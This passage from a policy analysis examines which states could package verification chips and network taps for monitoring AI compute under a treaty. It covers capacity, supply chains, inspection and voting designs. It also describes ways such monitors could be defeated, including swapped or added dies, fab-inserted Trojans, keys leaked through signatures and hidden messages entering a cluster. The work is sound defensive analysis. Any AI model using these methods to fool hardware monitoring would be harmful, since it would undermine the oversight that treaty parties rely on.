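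Copper links are especially difficult. Cankaya reports that a receiver on the fastest ones, at 224 gigabits a second, may have to compensate for a loss of 45 decibels, which leaves about one thirty-thousandth of the original power. The receiver has to measure the signal more than 100 billion times a second and use heavy digital processing to work out which bits it represents. Commercial chips that do this mostly use leading or near-leading process nodes.

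The two main parts of an optical receiver have different manufacturing requirements. An amplifier strengthens the faint current from the light sensor, and a processor then recovers the bits. Cankaya cites an amplifier that handled 112 billion pulses a second and was made on a 55-nanometre process, and Kawahara and colleagues made their transmitter's driver on a 130-nanometre process. Both processes combine ordinary transistors with a faster type made with silicon and germanium. A state with an old fab wouldn't necessarily have such a process, but the process needs much less precise equipment than a leading node does.

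The digital processor is harder to avoid, particularly in a tap. The splitter would send only 5 or 10 percent of the light to the tap so that the main link kept working. Cankaya estimates that on a 400-gigabit link, a 10 percent share would give a good receiver between slightly too little light and nearly twice what it needs. Without digital or analogue correction of the signal, the receiver would need about twice as much light. Cankaya expects the processor in a transceiver to be difficult to secure, so a state has good reason to choose links slow enough not to need one.

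The fastest optical parts are also moving into more complex packages. *2.5D co-packaged optical I/O chipsets on a SiON/Si interposer* (2026) describes an optical link with four channels of about 106 gigabits a second each, mounted on a silicon interposer. Plug-in optical modules reach such speeds without an interposer. But if accelerator makers build the optics into their own packages, there will be fewer places to connect taps and fewer standard parts to use for them.

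### A package between the usual two

Most of the connections in the table need flip-chip packaging. The debate over national verification chips usually contrasts wire bonding, which many countries can do, with the advanced packaging in AI accelerators, but flip-chip is a third option. Its connections are short enough for fast links, and it doesn't need an interposer, stacked dies, or the accelerator maker's help with assembly. A state could use it to package its own interlock for a network card and test the interlock before anyone installed it.

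Flip-chip can also join dies inside one package. *A Pin- and Power-Efficient … SerDes* (International Solid-State Circuits Conference, 2016) describes a 28-nanometre circuit that sends data up to 12 millimetres between dies over a low-cost substrate. At 20.83 gigabits a second per wire, about 315 wires would carry as much as the 1,024 lines of an HBM3 stack running at 6.4 gigabits a second each. The accelerator would need matching circuits, so the link couldn't connect a checking die to existing memory. But it suggests that a future accelerator could have a checking die beside it without an interposer, if the accelerator's designer agreed.

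Flip-chip packages vary widely in how hard they are to make. A server processor has thousands of bumps and a substrate with many layers of fine wiring. By contrast, *Multi-channel high-speed flip-chip packaging platform for thin-film lithium niobate photonic circuits* describes an optical chip mounted face down on a circuit board with just 81 contacts, at least half a millimetre apart. Thirteen of the chip's channels had board wiring that could carry signals above 50 gigahertz. In 2009, Fermilab was learning to mount bare dies on circuit boards with a flip-chip machine it had bought for the purpose.

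A tap for a 100-gigabit link might be able to use this coarse flip-chip method. With four lanes in each direction, it would need only 16 signal contacts, plus power, ground and a slow link for the hashes. At half-millimetre spacing, 81 contacts would fit on a die about 4.5 millimetres square, so the state would waste some silicon but could avoid the fine substrate that processors need. Somebody would have to build a tap to test the method, because a tap has to power its logic and get rid of heat, and an optical chip mostly doesn't.

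## Which states can do which kind of packaging

In 2022, China had 30 percent of world capacity for assembly, test and packaging, Taiwan had 28 percent, Southeast Asia had around 20 percent, and the United States had only 3 percent, according to *Dominance by Design* (Stewart 2025), testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress. South Korea, Japan, Europe and everyone else shared the remaining fifth. These figures count plants by location, regardless of who owns them.

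These shares are a poor guide to which states could package verification chips, partly because even a generous programme would need only about 60 million chips a year. By Stewart's count, the United States imported 1.6 billion integrated circuits directly from China in 2024, a small part of world chip trade. A state with a fraction of a percent of world capacity could have far more capacity than it needs.

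The shares also combine very different kinds of work. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), the source of Stewart's figures, divides a $95 billion market into $51 billion of conventional packaging, which is mostly wire bonding, and $44 billion of "advanced" packaging. The industry usually counts flip-chip as advanced, so a plant that flips phone chips onto a cheap substrate can be in the same category as one that assembles AI accelerators. The association says only a small part of the advanced category involves joining several dies with very precise methods, and few companies can do it.

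### Defence lines in the United States

The United States packages few commercial chips because the work is labour-intensive and profit margins are low. It still has many wire-bonding lines, since its military doesn't want to send sensitive chips abroad.

The Defense Microelectronics Activity's *Trusted Supplier Program* accredits companies for each stage of production, including packaging and test. For systems covered by its rules, the US military must use an accredited supplier when it orders a chip custom-made for its own use. The supplier has to keep a chain of custody and protect the chip from tampering and reverse engineering, and a verification chip would need much the same safeguards.

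In 2017 about 30 sites were accredited for packaging. They included the National Security Agency's microelectronics group at Fort Meade, the Kansas City plant that makes non-nuclear parts for nuclear weapons, and NEOTech in California, the manufacturer that shortened its wire-pull tests. Honeywell's site in Plymouth, Minnesota, was accredited for design, fabrication, packaging and test, so the company could take a chip from drawing to finished part itself. The scheme has grown a little since then. Chen and Shen counted 83 firms across all the stages in *US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms*.

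Some of these lines are small. DPA Components International's *Custom Assembly, Packaging and Qualification* describes a single clean room where the company does every step to military and space standards, from preparing the wafer to sealing the package. The room is Class 10,000, meaning each cubic foot of air may contain up to 10,000 particles of half a micrometre or more, far more than a modern fab would allow. The company seals its dies in airtight packages instead of moulding plastic around them, which costs more but protects them better from moisture.

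The defence agency describes the government's needs as typically low-volume, so these lines may not have the staff or testers for millions of chips. But a single modern bonding machine could bond enough chips for a large agreement, and a country with dozens of accredited sites could house one. The United States' 3 percent share is therefore not an obstacle for wire-bonded chips.

### Wire bonding elsewhere

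China, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all have large commercial packaging industries. SEMI (2026), the chip equipment makers' association, lists more than 820 assembly and test facilities worldwide, with the largest recent additions to its database in China and Taiwan. China's main packaging companies, JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, could each package a small security chip on an existing line.

Malaysia has the largest share of Southeast Asia's chip packaging capacity, and the Philippines has a long-established industry that includes Texas Instruments plants in Baguio and Clark. Foreign companies own much of this capacity. Each government could hardly expect a company from a rival country to package its verification chips in secret, so it would probably want its own packaging line. It could recruit experienced local engineers to run the line, a large advantage over a state with no packaging industry.

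Foreign companies can also cancel plants or move work elsewhere. The Semiconductor Industry Association expected Costa Rica's capacity to grow because of Intel's plant there, and it listed an Intel plant in Wrocław, Poland, among new investments. In 2025 Intel cancelled the Polish plant and decided to move its Costa Rican assembly work to Vietnam and Malaysia.

The European Union has some industrial packaging lines, such as STMicroelectronics' plant in Malta and Amkor's in Portugal, though European chipmakers do much of their packaging in Asia. The United Kingdom has low-volume specialists, including Alter Technology in Livingston and Custom Interconnect in Andover. Such a specialist could package thousands of chips for a treaty, and probably many more with a faster bonder and more testing.

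India is building a commercial packaging industry. *Status of the Advanced Packaging Industry 2026* (2026), by the market research firm Yole Group, counts more than six Indian companies that are starting with older kinds of packaging and plan to move to advanced packaging later. India also has a state-owned laboratory at Mohali that fabricates chips on a 180-nanometre process and packages them. This process is much more advanced than the 800-nanometre technology that Wahby and colleagues assumed for India, and it may already be enough to make a simple signing chip entirely in India.

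In Brazil, HT Micron packages memory chips, and the American government has approved it to handle advanced ones. ASE, the Taiwanese company that leads the packaging industry, has announced a plant in São Paulo. Brazil has very little chip fabrication, so it would have to import most of its dies.

Russia has both old fabs and packaging lines. Mikron, near Moscow, makes chips for bank cards and identity documents, and GS Nanotech packages chips in the Kaliningrad region. They should be able to make wire-bonded verification chips as long as they can get supplies. Many countries ban exports of chipmaking equipment to Russia, so a treaty under which Russia makes its own chips might need an exemption for a few bonders and testers.

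A state with no packaging industry could probably build a wire-bonding line in one to two years if it could hire experienced engineers. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* that equipment for advanced packaging takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, and wire bonders shouldn't take longer. The state could prepare a clean room while it waited. It would then need several months to install the machines, adjust the process, and make trial lots. Each round of stress tests would take another six weeks, so one failed round would use up much of the slack in a one-year plan.

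A treaty party wouldn't need a full commercial industry, which takes far longer to build and depends on foreign investment. The Semiconductor Industry Association forecasts that Vietnam's share of world capacity will grow from less than 1 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2032, helped by a $1.6 billion Amkor plant in Bac Ninh.

### What a wire-bonding line has to import

Few states make their own packaging equipment. Kulicke & Soffa and ASMPT, both with headquarters in Singapore, are the leading makers of wire bonders, and Shinkawa of Japan also makes them. Disco, also Japanese, dominates the market for dicing saws. Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States make most of the large chip testers. Chinese companies make all these types of machines, but China's packaging companies have long relied heavily on foreign equipment.

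The materials also come from a small group of countries. The Semiconductor Industry Association says most leading materials companies are in Japan, the United States and the European Union. The order is different by revenue. Stewart attributes 28 percent to Taiwanese companies, 18 percent each to Chinese and South Korean companies, and 12 percent to Japanese companies. Both sources include silicon wafers and other fab materials, so neither shows exactly who could cut off supplies to a packaging line.

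A verification programme would need very small quantities of packaging materials. The table gives estimated quantities for a million chips, assuming that each package is 4 millimetres square with 40 wires of 2 millimetres each, and that each leadframe strip holds 300 chips. The storage times are typical, but suppliers' limits vary.

| Import | Needed for a million chips | How long it keeps |
|---|---|---|
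| Gold wire, 25 micrometres thick | 80 kilometres, or about 0.8 kilograms | Years |
| Leadframes | About 3,300 strips | A year or more in dry nitrogen |
| Moulding compound | About 50 kilograms, with waste | Up to about a year, refrigerated |
| Die-attach glue | Less than a litre | Up to about a year, frozen |
| Ceramic bonding tubes | About 40, if each lasts a million wires | Indefinitely |

A state could store a decade's supply of wire in a desk drawer. The moulding compound and glue are harder to stockpile because they slowly cure, even in cold storage. If a supplier stopped shipping them, the assembly line would have to stop within about a year unless the state found a substitute. It could use airtight ceramic packages, which need no moulding compound and let an assembler attach the die with a metal alloy instead of glue, but it would then need a source of those packages.

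Stockpiling finished chips would be simpler. A million of them occupy about 14 litres, not counting the trays. A state that expected an embargo could make several years' supply while it still had materials, but it would have to wait to load the keys and firmware until it needed the chips. Fixing a flaw in the silicon would also require new dies and more packaging.

A wire bonder can run for many years, but a locked software licence could suddenly stop it and any spare of the same model, so a spare from another maker would be safer. Used bonders are widely available because commercial plants replace them when faster models come out.

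Most of these imports are easy to inspect. Engineers can measure wire and leadframes, look at them under a microscope, and melt down a sample. A bonder can't add a circuit to the die, but it can make weak joints, by fault or design. Pull tests and ageing tests should catch many of those.

The tester needs more care because a compromised one could approve bad chips or copy the keys it loads. Such a simple chip doesn't need a million-dollar tester, so a state could build a simple one from its own circuit boards, or at least load the keys on a separate machine it built itself.

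### Flip-chip packaging

Flip-chip packaging is common in the large Asian industries. The Chinese company Tongfu packages AMD's main processors at two plants that AMD once owned, in Suzhou and in Penang, Malaysia. Wilcox (2026), in *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*, reports that AMD bought $1.5 billion of services from the Tongfu joint venture in the first nine months of 2025, and judges that no other supplier could handle that volume. A company that packages server processors at that volume could easily package a network tap's hashing chip.

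In the United States, Intel packages its own processors, and IBM has long done flip-chip work across the border in Bromont, Quebec. The American defence scheme was designed to keep chips out of foreign hands, but it made an exception for a close ally when it accredited the Bromont plant for packaging in 2017. Small treaty parties might similarly share a packaging line with a neighbour they trust.

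The substrate is the main import. Flip-chip processors sit on layered substrates made with an insulating film called ABF. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* notes that production of these substrates is concentrated in Japan and Taiwan. Yole Group also lists a glass fibre from one Japanese company, Nittobo, among the materials in short supply. Substrates are specific to a chip's design, so a state can't stockpile generic ones as it can wire, but it could order several years' worth once it had settled on a design.

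A state with only a wire-bonding line may be able to do coarse flip-chip work. A ball bonder can press a gold ball onto each contact on the die and snip off the wire, leaving a bump. Another machine then turns the die over and presses it onto a circuit board. This method is too slow for processors with thousands of contacts, but it suits a tap with 81 contacts at half-millimetre spacing. The state would still need an accurate placement machine, a good circuit board, and engineers who know how to keep the joints from cracking as the die and board expand.

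Even with the machines, the skills can take years to develop. Russia turned to domestic packaging for its Baikal processors after sanctions cut Baikal off from its Taiwanese suppliers. Russian press reports in 2024 said that more than half of a batch packaged in Russia was defective, and blamed badly adjusted equipment and a shortage of skilled staff. These processors are much more complicated than a tap, so a state might do better with a simple chip. But a state should probably learn to package chips while it still has access to foreign packaging.

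### Advanced packaging in late 2026

Taiwan dominates the packaging of AI accelerators. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, calls its main packaging method CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), and Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators all depend on it. According to Tom's Hardware, all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity was in Taiwan as of July 2026. Other companies have competing methods, so Taiwan doesn't have the whole market, and no official figures give each country's share.

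TSMC's CoWoS capacity is growing quickly but is still too small to meet demand. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), based on Taiwanese trade news, estimates that TSMC will be able to process 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026 and plans 260,000 by 2028. In September, Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) reported that capacity was still short and that Nvidia and Apple had most of TSMC's advanced resources. A treaty body that wanted a checking die in every accelerator would need changes to the industry's busiest production lines.

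South Korea and Japan matter mainly for memory. SK Hynix and Samsung make high-bandwidth memory in South Korea, and Micron makes it in Taiwan and Japan. The chiplet that Petrie wants to put beneath the memory would therefore have to go to one of those three places first.

Intel, which stacks its own chips in New Mexico, is the only company doing advanced packaging at large scale in the United States. Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million of its AI chips in 2028. Intel has also opened its advanced packaging to smaller defence suppliers through a Pentagon programme. Defense and Munitions reported that SkyWater has a defence contract worth up to $190 million to expand fan-out packaging in Florida. This method spreads a die's connections through thin layers of wiring built around it. Intel's and SkyWater's lines could help the American government make its own verification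 chips, but they don't package Nvidia's accelerators.

Several plants that would do so are on the way:

- Amkor broke ground on a campus in Peoria, Arizona, in October 2025. It expects to finish the first factory in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028. In September 2026, Amkor raised the planned investment from $7 billion to about $12 billion and said a second phase would be complete by the end of 2029.
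- TSMC plans to have its own CoWoS line in Arizona before 2029. On 4 December 2026 it broke ground on the fifth phase of its campus there, and EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) lists packaging facilities among the plans.
- SK Hynix is building a $3.87 billion memory packaging plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, and aims for mass production in the second half of 2028.

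TSMC signed a ten-year agreement in June to buy packaging and testing from Amkor (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S*, 2026). A month later, Nvidia agreed to prepay Amkor $1.5 billion for its Arizona expansion (Stanciuc, *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*, 2026). But Tom's Hardware does not expect the first accelerators fabricated and packaged in the United States, with memory also packaged there, until around 2028 or 2029. Until then, an American accelerator with a checking die inside would almost certainly need help from Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. That would complicate any arrangement to station Chinese inspectors at the packaging plant.

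China packages its own AI chips, and Tongfu told investors in March 2026 that it was working on chiplet packaging. A Chinese securities report from the same month, quoted by Wilcox, treated advanced packaging as the factor that will limit the country's supply of AI computing. In 2024 the United States restricted sales of advanced packaging equipment and high-bandwidth memory to China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Some experts it cites consider the memory a key chokepoint. China could probably still place its own checking dies in its accelerators because it controls the packaging lines, though it would make fewer accelerators than it wants.

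### The approved list and the AMD licence

American export rules treat packaging as a security matter mainly for advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) introduced a list of approved packaging companies. Wilcox explains that exporters need a licence if any other company packages their advanced computing chips. This is meant to stop a Chinese customer from passing off a powerful AI chip as a weaker one with a packager's help.

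The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740* (2025) names 24 approved companies as of June 2025. Nine are Taiwanese, six are South Korean and five are American. The others include HT Micron in Brazil, KESM in Malaysia and Shinko in Japan. Chinese companies cannot be approved, because the rule excludes any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a country under an American arms embargo. That also excludes Tongfu's plant in Malaysia.

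The list wouldn't prevent China from packaging a small chip made on a mature node. According to the Congressional Research Service, mature-node technology and materials remain open to China, and Asia Times describes Chinese packaging as relatively immune to American restrictions. The list would matter if a Chinese company had to assemble a checking die into an American accelerator, because that would require a licence or a change in the rules.

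A company that applies to join the list must allow American officials to review its site, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. Some packagers may therefore already accept visits from a foreign government as a condition of doing business, which could be useful for a treaty. However, a treaty would require much more intrusive inspections, carried out by a rival state.

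Export controls came too late to affect Tongfu's American technology. In April 2016, AMD sold 85 percent of its two packaging plants, in Suzhou and Penang, to Tongfu's affiliates for about $371 million. Roughly three quarters of the money came from China's state chip fund. The deal included a permanent, irrevocable and royalty-free licence to AMD's packaging technology. Tongfu may use the technology for any customer, but only at those plants, and it keeps the licence even if AMD sells its remaining shares.

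Wilcox describes the licensed technology as the foundation for advanced packaging. The technology is probably closer to flip-chip than to the interposer work in current accelerators, since TSMC packages AMD's own MI300X accelerator. Tongfu lists Huawei's chip design company as an important customer in its filing, but Wilcox found no public record that Tongfu had used AMD's methods for Huawei's chips. The licence matters for verification mostly because it confirms that China can do high-quality flip-chip work without further American permission.

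The next table summarises what each state could do at the end of 2026. The entries are judgements, since published figures don't break down national capacity this way.

| State | Wire bonding | Flip-chip | AI accelerator packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Very large industry | Large industry | Yes, short of memory and equipment |
| Taiwan | Very large industry | Large industry | Dominant |
| South Korea | Large industry | Large industry | Yes, strongest in memory |
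| Japan | Industry | Industry, plus substrates | Some, mostly memory |
| United States | Small industry and many defence lines | Intel and smaller lines | Intel now, others from 2028 |
| Malaysia | Large industry, much of it foreign-owned | Large foreign-owned plants | Limited, foreign-owned |
| Philippines | Large industry, much of it foreign-owned | Some | No |
| European Union | Moderate industry | Some | Research and pilot lines |
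| United Kingdom | Small specialists | Small specialists | No |
| India | New industry and a state laboratory | Starting | No |
| Russia | Small industry | Small, with high defect rates reported | No |
| Brazil | Small industry, mainly memory | Little | No |
| States with no packaging | Possible in one to two years | Simple designs, more slowly | No |

Almost every treaty party could do wire bonding if it started preparing a year or two in advance. This is not at all true of accelerator packaging. Flip-chip packaging falls between the two, though for a simple tap, the number of states that could do it might be closer to the number for wire bonding.

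### Packaging a die that someone else made

Many states could package a verification chip but couldn't fabricate one. Vietnam and Costa Rica have had packaging plants for years without commercial fabs. Most states that built a new wire-bonding line would also lack a commercial fab, so they would have to import dies.

States that buy dies should at least have a choice of sellers. The Semiconductor Industry Association expects capacity for logic chips at 28 nanometres and older to exceed demand substantially. According to industry data that Stewart cites, supply at 22 and 28 nanometres will be 230 percent above demand by 2027. Most of the extra capacity is in China, so a state that wanted dies from outside China might pay more, but the dies are so small that the price per chip would still be low.

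A state that assembles imported dies decides which dies go into which machines, so the fab can't aim a doctored die at a particular data centre. The state can keep the dies in its own custody from the day the wafers arrive. It also runs the final test, installs the firmware, and loads the keys, so no foreign factory needs to handle the secrets.

Wire bonding also lets the assembler choose which of the die's contacts to connect, and a contact with no wire can't carry a signal out of the package. A die usually has extra contacts for testing and debugging. The state could use these to examine the die, then leave them unconnected and mould plastic over them, so that an attacker would have to open the package to reach them.

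Bare dies are also easier to examine than finished chips. If the fab had altered 1 percent of the dies, the state could take 300 at random and have a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered die. With small dies, that would use about 4 percent of one wafer. Detecting the alteration in a sampled die is harder than getting an altered die into the sample. If the fab had changed the masks, every die would have the same flaw, and examining 300 would be no better than examining a few very carefully. The worst Trojans, such as those that change only the doping, might go undetected even then.

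The state can't control what the circuit does, and some attacks would work even if the packaging were perfect. A die that generates its own key could use one from a short list that the fab knows. Loading a key from outside prevents this. A die could also hide pieces of the key in its signatures if the signing method uses random numbers. Some methods always give the same signature for the same key and record, so the state could calculate the correct signature on its own computer and compare. That would catch a die that gives a different signature during testing, but a Trojan might stay inactive until a particular date or message.

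A state could reduce the risk by buying dies from fabs in rival countries, perhaps one in China and one in Taiwan, and requiring both dies to sign every log entry. Someone would then need both keys to forge a log. The two dies could share one wire-bonded package, though separate packages would make it harder for one die to interfere with the other. This approach works better for signing than for secrecy, because one malicious die is enough to leak data that both can read.

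None of this would satisfy Cankaya's strict rule. Only states with their own fabs could meet it: China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the United States, several European countries, and a few others such as India, Russia, Singapore and Malaysia. The group will not grow quickly. The OECD finds that most new fab capacity is going to economies that already make many chips, and that India is adding the most among the rest.

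## Whether assembling a chip at home makes the other side trust it

A state that packages its own verification chips gains control over them, but the other side has only that state's word for what is inside the finished package. If China assembles the chips that monitor Chinese data centres, the American verifier has little more reason to believe the chips' records than records typed by Chinese officials. If the United States assembles them, the Chinese operator has to worry about spying instead.

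Nuclear arms control calls these two concerns certification and authentication. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain that certification is how the inspected state satisfies itself that a measuring device is safe and won't leak secrets. Authentication is how the inspector satisfies itself that the device works as expected and that nobody has tampered with it. Home assembly helps with certification if the prover does it or with authentication if the verifier does it, but never with both.

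### Who supplies the chip

The prover could supply the chip, the verifier could supply it, or each could supply its own and compare the outputs.

| Supplier | Who risks deception | Who risks spying or sabotage | What the parties still have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover | Verifier | Nobody, as far as the chip is concerned | Whether the chip follows the agreed design, and whether anyone has a copy of its key |
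| Verifier | Verifier, if the prover alters the chip after delivery | Prover | Everything the chip sends out, and its condition after delivery |
| Both | Neither, as long as its own chip works | Prover, if data escapes by a route nobody monitors | The wiring, the enclosure, and the cause of any disagreement |

A prover that builds the chip can make it sign false statements. Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) describes the same difficulty with warhead inspections: a country that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make the machine show a green light whenever it likes. Baker and colleagues think strong hardware checks matter most when, as here, the verifier relies on a device that untrusted suppliers provide and the prover operates.

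A verifier that builds the chip can use suppliers it trusts. It could also run the same calculation on devices from several suppliers, which would expose a backdoor in one of them unless the suppliers had coordinated. But the prover then has to worry that the chip will steal data or report violations that never happened. The chip also operates in the prover's building, where the prover's engineers have time to study it.

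Under New START, the American–Russian treaty in force from 2011 to 2026, an inspecting state that brought its own radiation detectors had to send them, or copies, to the host country 30 days before an inspection. With an inspector present, the host could examine them for eight hours and partly take them apart. The host also stored them between uses. Vavrek and colleagues call this kind of access a prime opportunity for tampering, and assume a host could defeat most seals and locks without leaving a trace.

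Their remedy is for the inspector to run the device through a secret, random series of settings before the host receives it, then repeat the series when it comes back and compare the results. They tried this on a gamma-ray detector, and it detected both types of tampering they tested. One attack duplicated about 10 percent of the readings during the hours of an inspection, so that a weapon missing a tenth of its nuclear material would pass. The method should be easier to use on a signing chip, because a chip can give exactly the same output for the same input every time, while radioactive decay is random. It wouldn't reveal an added circuit that gave the correct output on every test and did harm in some other way.

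If each side supplies its own chip, neither has to trust the other's. With the network taps described earlier, for example, the prover recomputes every hash itself. Cankaya acknowledges in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that the design controls hidden messages leaving a cluster, but not those entering it. A prover could therefore start a forbidden job with an innocent-looking request, though it would struggle to get the results out.

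The arrangement is riskier when the chips can stop the accelerator. Aarne and Petrie consider passing everything through two security processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then get a false result accepted on its own by using a backdoor. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device, as long as they believed the blocs weren't colluding. However, either bloc could disable the other's accelerators by making its own processor output something different.

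The circuit that compares the outputs also needs protection. Aarne and Petrie suggest several nested enclosures, each from a different bloc. They also consider having each bloc build the enclosures for its rival's accelerators, since each would want an enclosure that the other couldn't open. They reject this for the guarantee processor because its maker might hide a flaw that restricts the rival's accelerators in unexpected ways.

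### Inspection as a substitute for making the chip

Cankaya thinks inspectors can check splitters, cables and seals, and find out which side made a device. But under the rule in his 2026 working paper, a party can't rely on a chip that it didn't fabricate and assemble at home, no matter how the chip is inspected. He adds that an attacker can practise on a replica of the system for as long as necessary and use only the attacks that work reliably.

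Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about inspection. They suggest that all parties use the same open-source designs, keep them as simple as possible, and vet and perhaps develop them together. The prover would oversee manufacture and assembly, scan the finished devices, and take a random sample apart. The verifier could do similar vetting or use its own supply chain. They describe all this as challenging.

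To check a sampled chip, engineers remove its layers one at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope. They compare the pictures with the agreed layout, then check whether that layout produces the agreed circuit. If one side also designed the chip, the other has to confirm that the design contains no backdoor. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by using a separate copy of the chip for each layer, so engineers can work on all the layers in parallel. This would be expensive for an AI accelerator, but a simple chip on an old process often has fewer than ten layers of wiring and costs very little.

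Scher and Thiergart also propose that international inspectors evaluate designs and check a few randomly chosen chips against those designs. They rate continuous inspection of fabs, with people and cameras, as highly feasible within a year. Aarne and Petrie would also lock the manufacturing equipment so that it produces only the agreed design unless an international representative approves a change. They would send chips from each production line to randomly chosen test sites, and finished devices to randomly chosen customers, so that someone who corrupted a batch couldn't direct it to a particular data centre.

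Cheap chips allow much heavier sampling than the one device in 1,000 that Aarne and Petrie suggest for accelerators. If inspectors took apart one chip in ten, they would have a 65 percent chance of including at least one of ten altered chips, compared with about 1 percent at the lower rate. A programme that needed 100,000 working chips would have to sacrifice about 11,000 more. It could afford to lose those chips, but probably couldn't afford full microscope studies of them all. Inspectors could dissolve the plastic from most of the sample, look at the dies under an ordinary microscope, and use an electron microscope on only a few.

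Inspecting a sample of chips does not check the ones in use. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) notes that most inspection methods either destroy a representative sample or require sending the real device to a distant laboratory, and the device may pass through many hands on the way back. The parties would need to guard the chips continuously between selection and installation, or inspect them where they are.

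### Exchanged and added dies

Whoever assembles a separate verification chip could swap its die or add another beside it, just as an accelerator's packager could swap a checking chiplet. The package would hide the change, and the label and contacts would stay the same.

Criminals have added a chip to a trusted device in this way. Ferradi, Géraud and colleagues (2015), in *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results*, examined forged bank cards from a group of about 40 that appeared in 2011. Each card contained a genuine chip from a stolen card and a second chip that sat between the genuine one and the shop's payment terminal. According to Security Affairs' *Crooks stole €600,000 in MitM attacks on EMV Cards*, the gang stole the €600,000 in nearly 7,000 transactions, which works out at about €15,000 per card.

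The genuine chip still had its valid keys. A treaty inspector who checked only that a verification chip could produce a valid signature might miss a similar addition, because the genuine die would still be there to sign. Ferradi and colleagues used X-rays, microscopes and electrical measurements to work out what was inside the cards.

Wire-bonded packages are fairly easy to X-ray. Ordinary X-rays pass through silicon so easily that they reveal little about the circuit, but Huang notes that they can show a die's size and the position of its wires. An extra die should therefore stand out in a package with one die and 40 wires, if the inspector has an image of a good chip for comparison. It would be harder to notice in an accelerator package, which already holds many dies. X-rays wouldn't expose a replacement die with the same size and contacts.

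Infrared light can reveal more, because silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths of about 1,100 nanometres. Huang removed the infrared filter from a digital camera and photographed chips through their backs. The pictures showed memory blocks and other large structures, down to details of about a micrometre. The smallest logic blocks on a 28-nanometre chip are about 0.8 micrometres tall, too small to make out. They would be roughly six times as tall on a 180-nanometre chip, so this inspection might be more useful for chips made with an old process.

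Huang would combine the pictures with a self-test. The test checks that the small circuits behave correctly, and the pictures rule out an extra circuit large enough to fake the test results.

The method needs the back of the die to be exposed. Many flip-chip packages leave it exposed, but in ordinary wire-bonded packages, glue and plastic cover it. The simplest package for a state to assemble is therefore one of the worst for checking the die afterwards. Inspectors could avoid this problem by attending the assembly and photographing each die before the machine glued it down, but they would then have to watch that die until the plastic had set.

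### Dies altered in the fab

If a die arrives with a Trojan in it, even an honest assembler will wire it up, test it, and load it with a genuine key.

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) suggests that even an electron microscope can miss some alterations. The researchers studied images of four chips made on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. Engineers build such chips from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each do one logical operation. On all four processes, the researchers found pairs of cells that did different things but looked the same, or almost the same, from behind. Most pairs were opposites, such as a cell that passes on a signal and one that reverses it.

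They used these pairs to design a backdoor for Ibex, a small open-source processor also in OpenTitan. The backdoor would give an ordinary program powers reserved for the system's most trusted software. An inspector using the same kind of images wouldn't have seen it. Lookalike pairs were most common at 28 nanometres, which gives older processes another small advantage.

The study also offers some support for joint vetting. Its image-matching method caught every swapped cell in an earlier test set, in which the swaps were less well chosen. Designers can also identify the lookalike pairs in advance and avoid them, with little effect on the chip's size or speed. Treaty parties working on a shared design could require this.

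But Dorschel and colleagues considered only an attacker who swaps one standard cell for another. They say no practical defence exists against a fab that can change whatever it likes. Such a fab could, for example, make the doping Trojans mentioned earlier. Special microscopy can sometimes reveal these Trojans, but inspecting a whole die this way would be costly and difficult.

Baker and colleagues have the stronger case on packaging, because inspectors can count dies, compare wires and watch an assembly line. The evidence favours Cankaya's caution about the silicon, at least when a hostile government controls the fab, as one might if a state imports its dies.

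### Two chips or three

Petrie and Aarne's proposal to let guarantee processors from several manufacturers vote offers another way to deal with bad silicon.

The number of chips makes a large difference to reliability. Suppose that one chip in 1,000 fails during a year, that failures are independent, and that nobody replaces a failed chip until the year ends. If p is the chance that a chip fails, two chips disagree with probability

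2p(1 − p) = 0.002

and a two-of-three majority fails with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.000003

The table applies this to 100,000 installations.

| Design | Installations with at least one failed chip | Installations that can't give a sound result |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 100 | 100 |
| Two chips that must agree | 200 | 200 |
| Three chips, majority decides | 300 | 0.3 |

Requiring two chips to agree would cause about four false alarms a week. If each disagreement stopped an accelerator, operators would soon complain. If each one led to an investigation, inspectors might start to treat disagreements as routine, which would help a cheater. A majority vote would nearly eliminate these interruptions, but engineers would have more failed chips to replace.

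The figure of 0.3 failures a year depends heavily on the chips failing independently. If a power surge or a shared design flaw disabled two chips at once in one of 100,000 installations each year, the total would more than quadruple, to 1.3.

Majority voting doesn't protect against deliberate failures if two of the three suppliers collude, because they can outvote the third every time and the installation will report their answer as the agreed one. A treaty between the United States and China would need a third supplier that neither side suspected of working for the other. China might regard an American chip and a Japanese chip as two American votes. Using two chips, one from each side, and requiring them to agree would at least give each side a veto.

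The parties could let the majority decide whether the accelerator keeps running, but record and investigate every disagreement. An outvoted supplier could then still raise the alarm. This would bring back some of the false alarms, about 300 a year, but none of them would stop any work.

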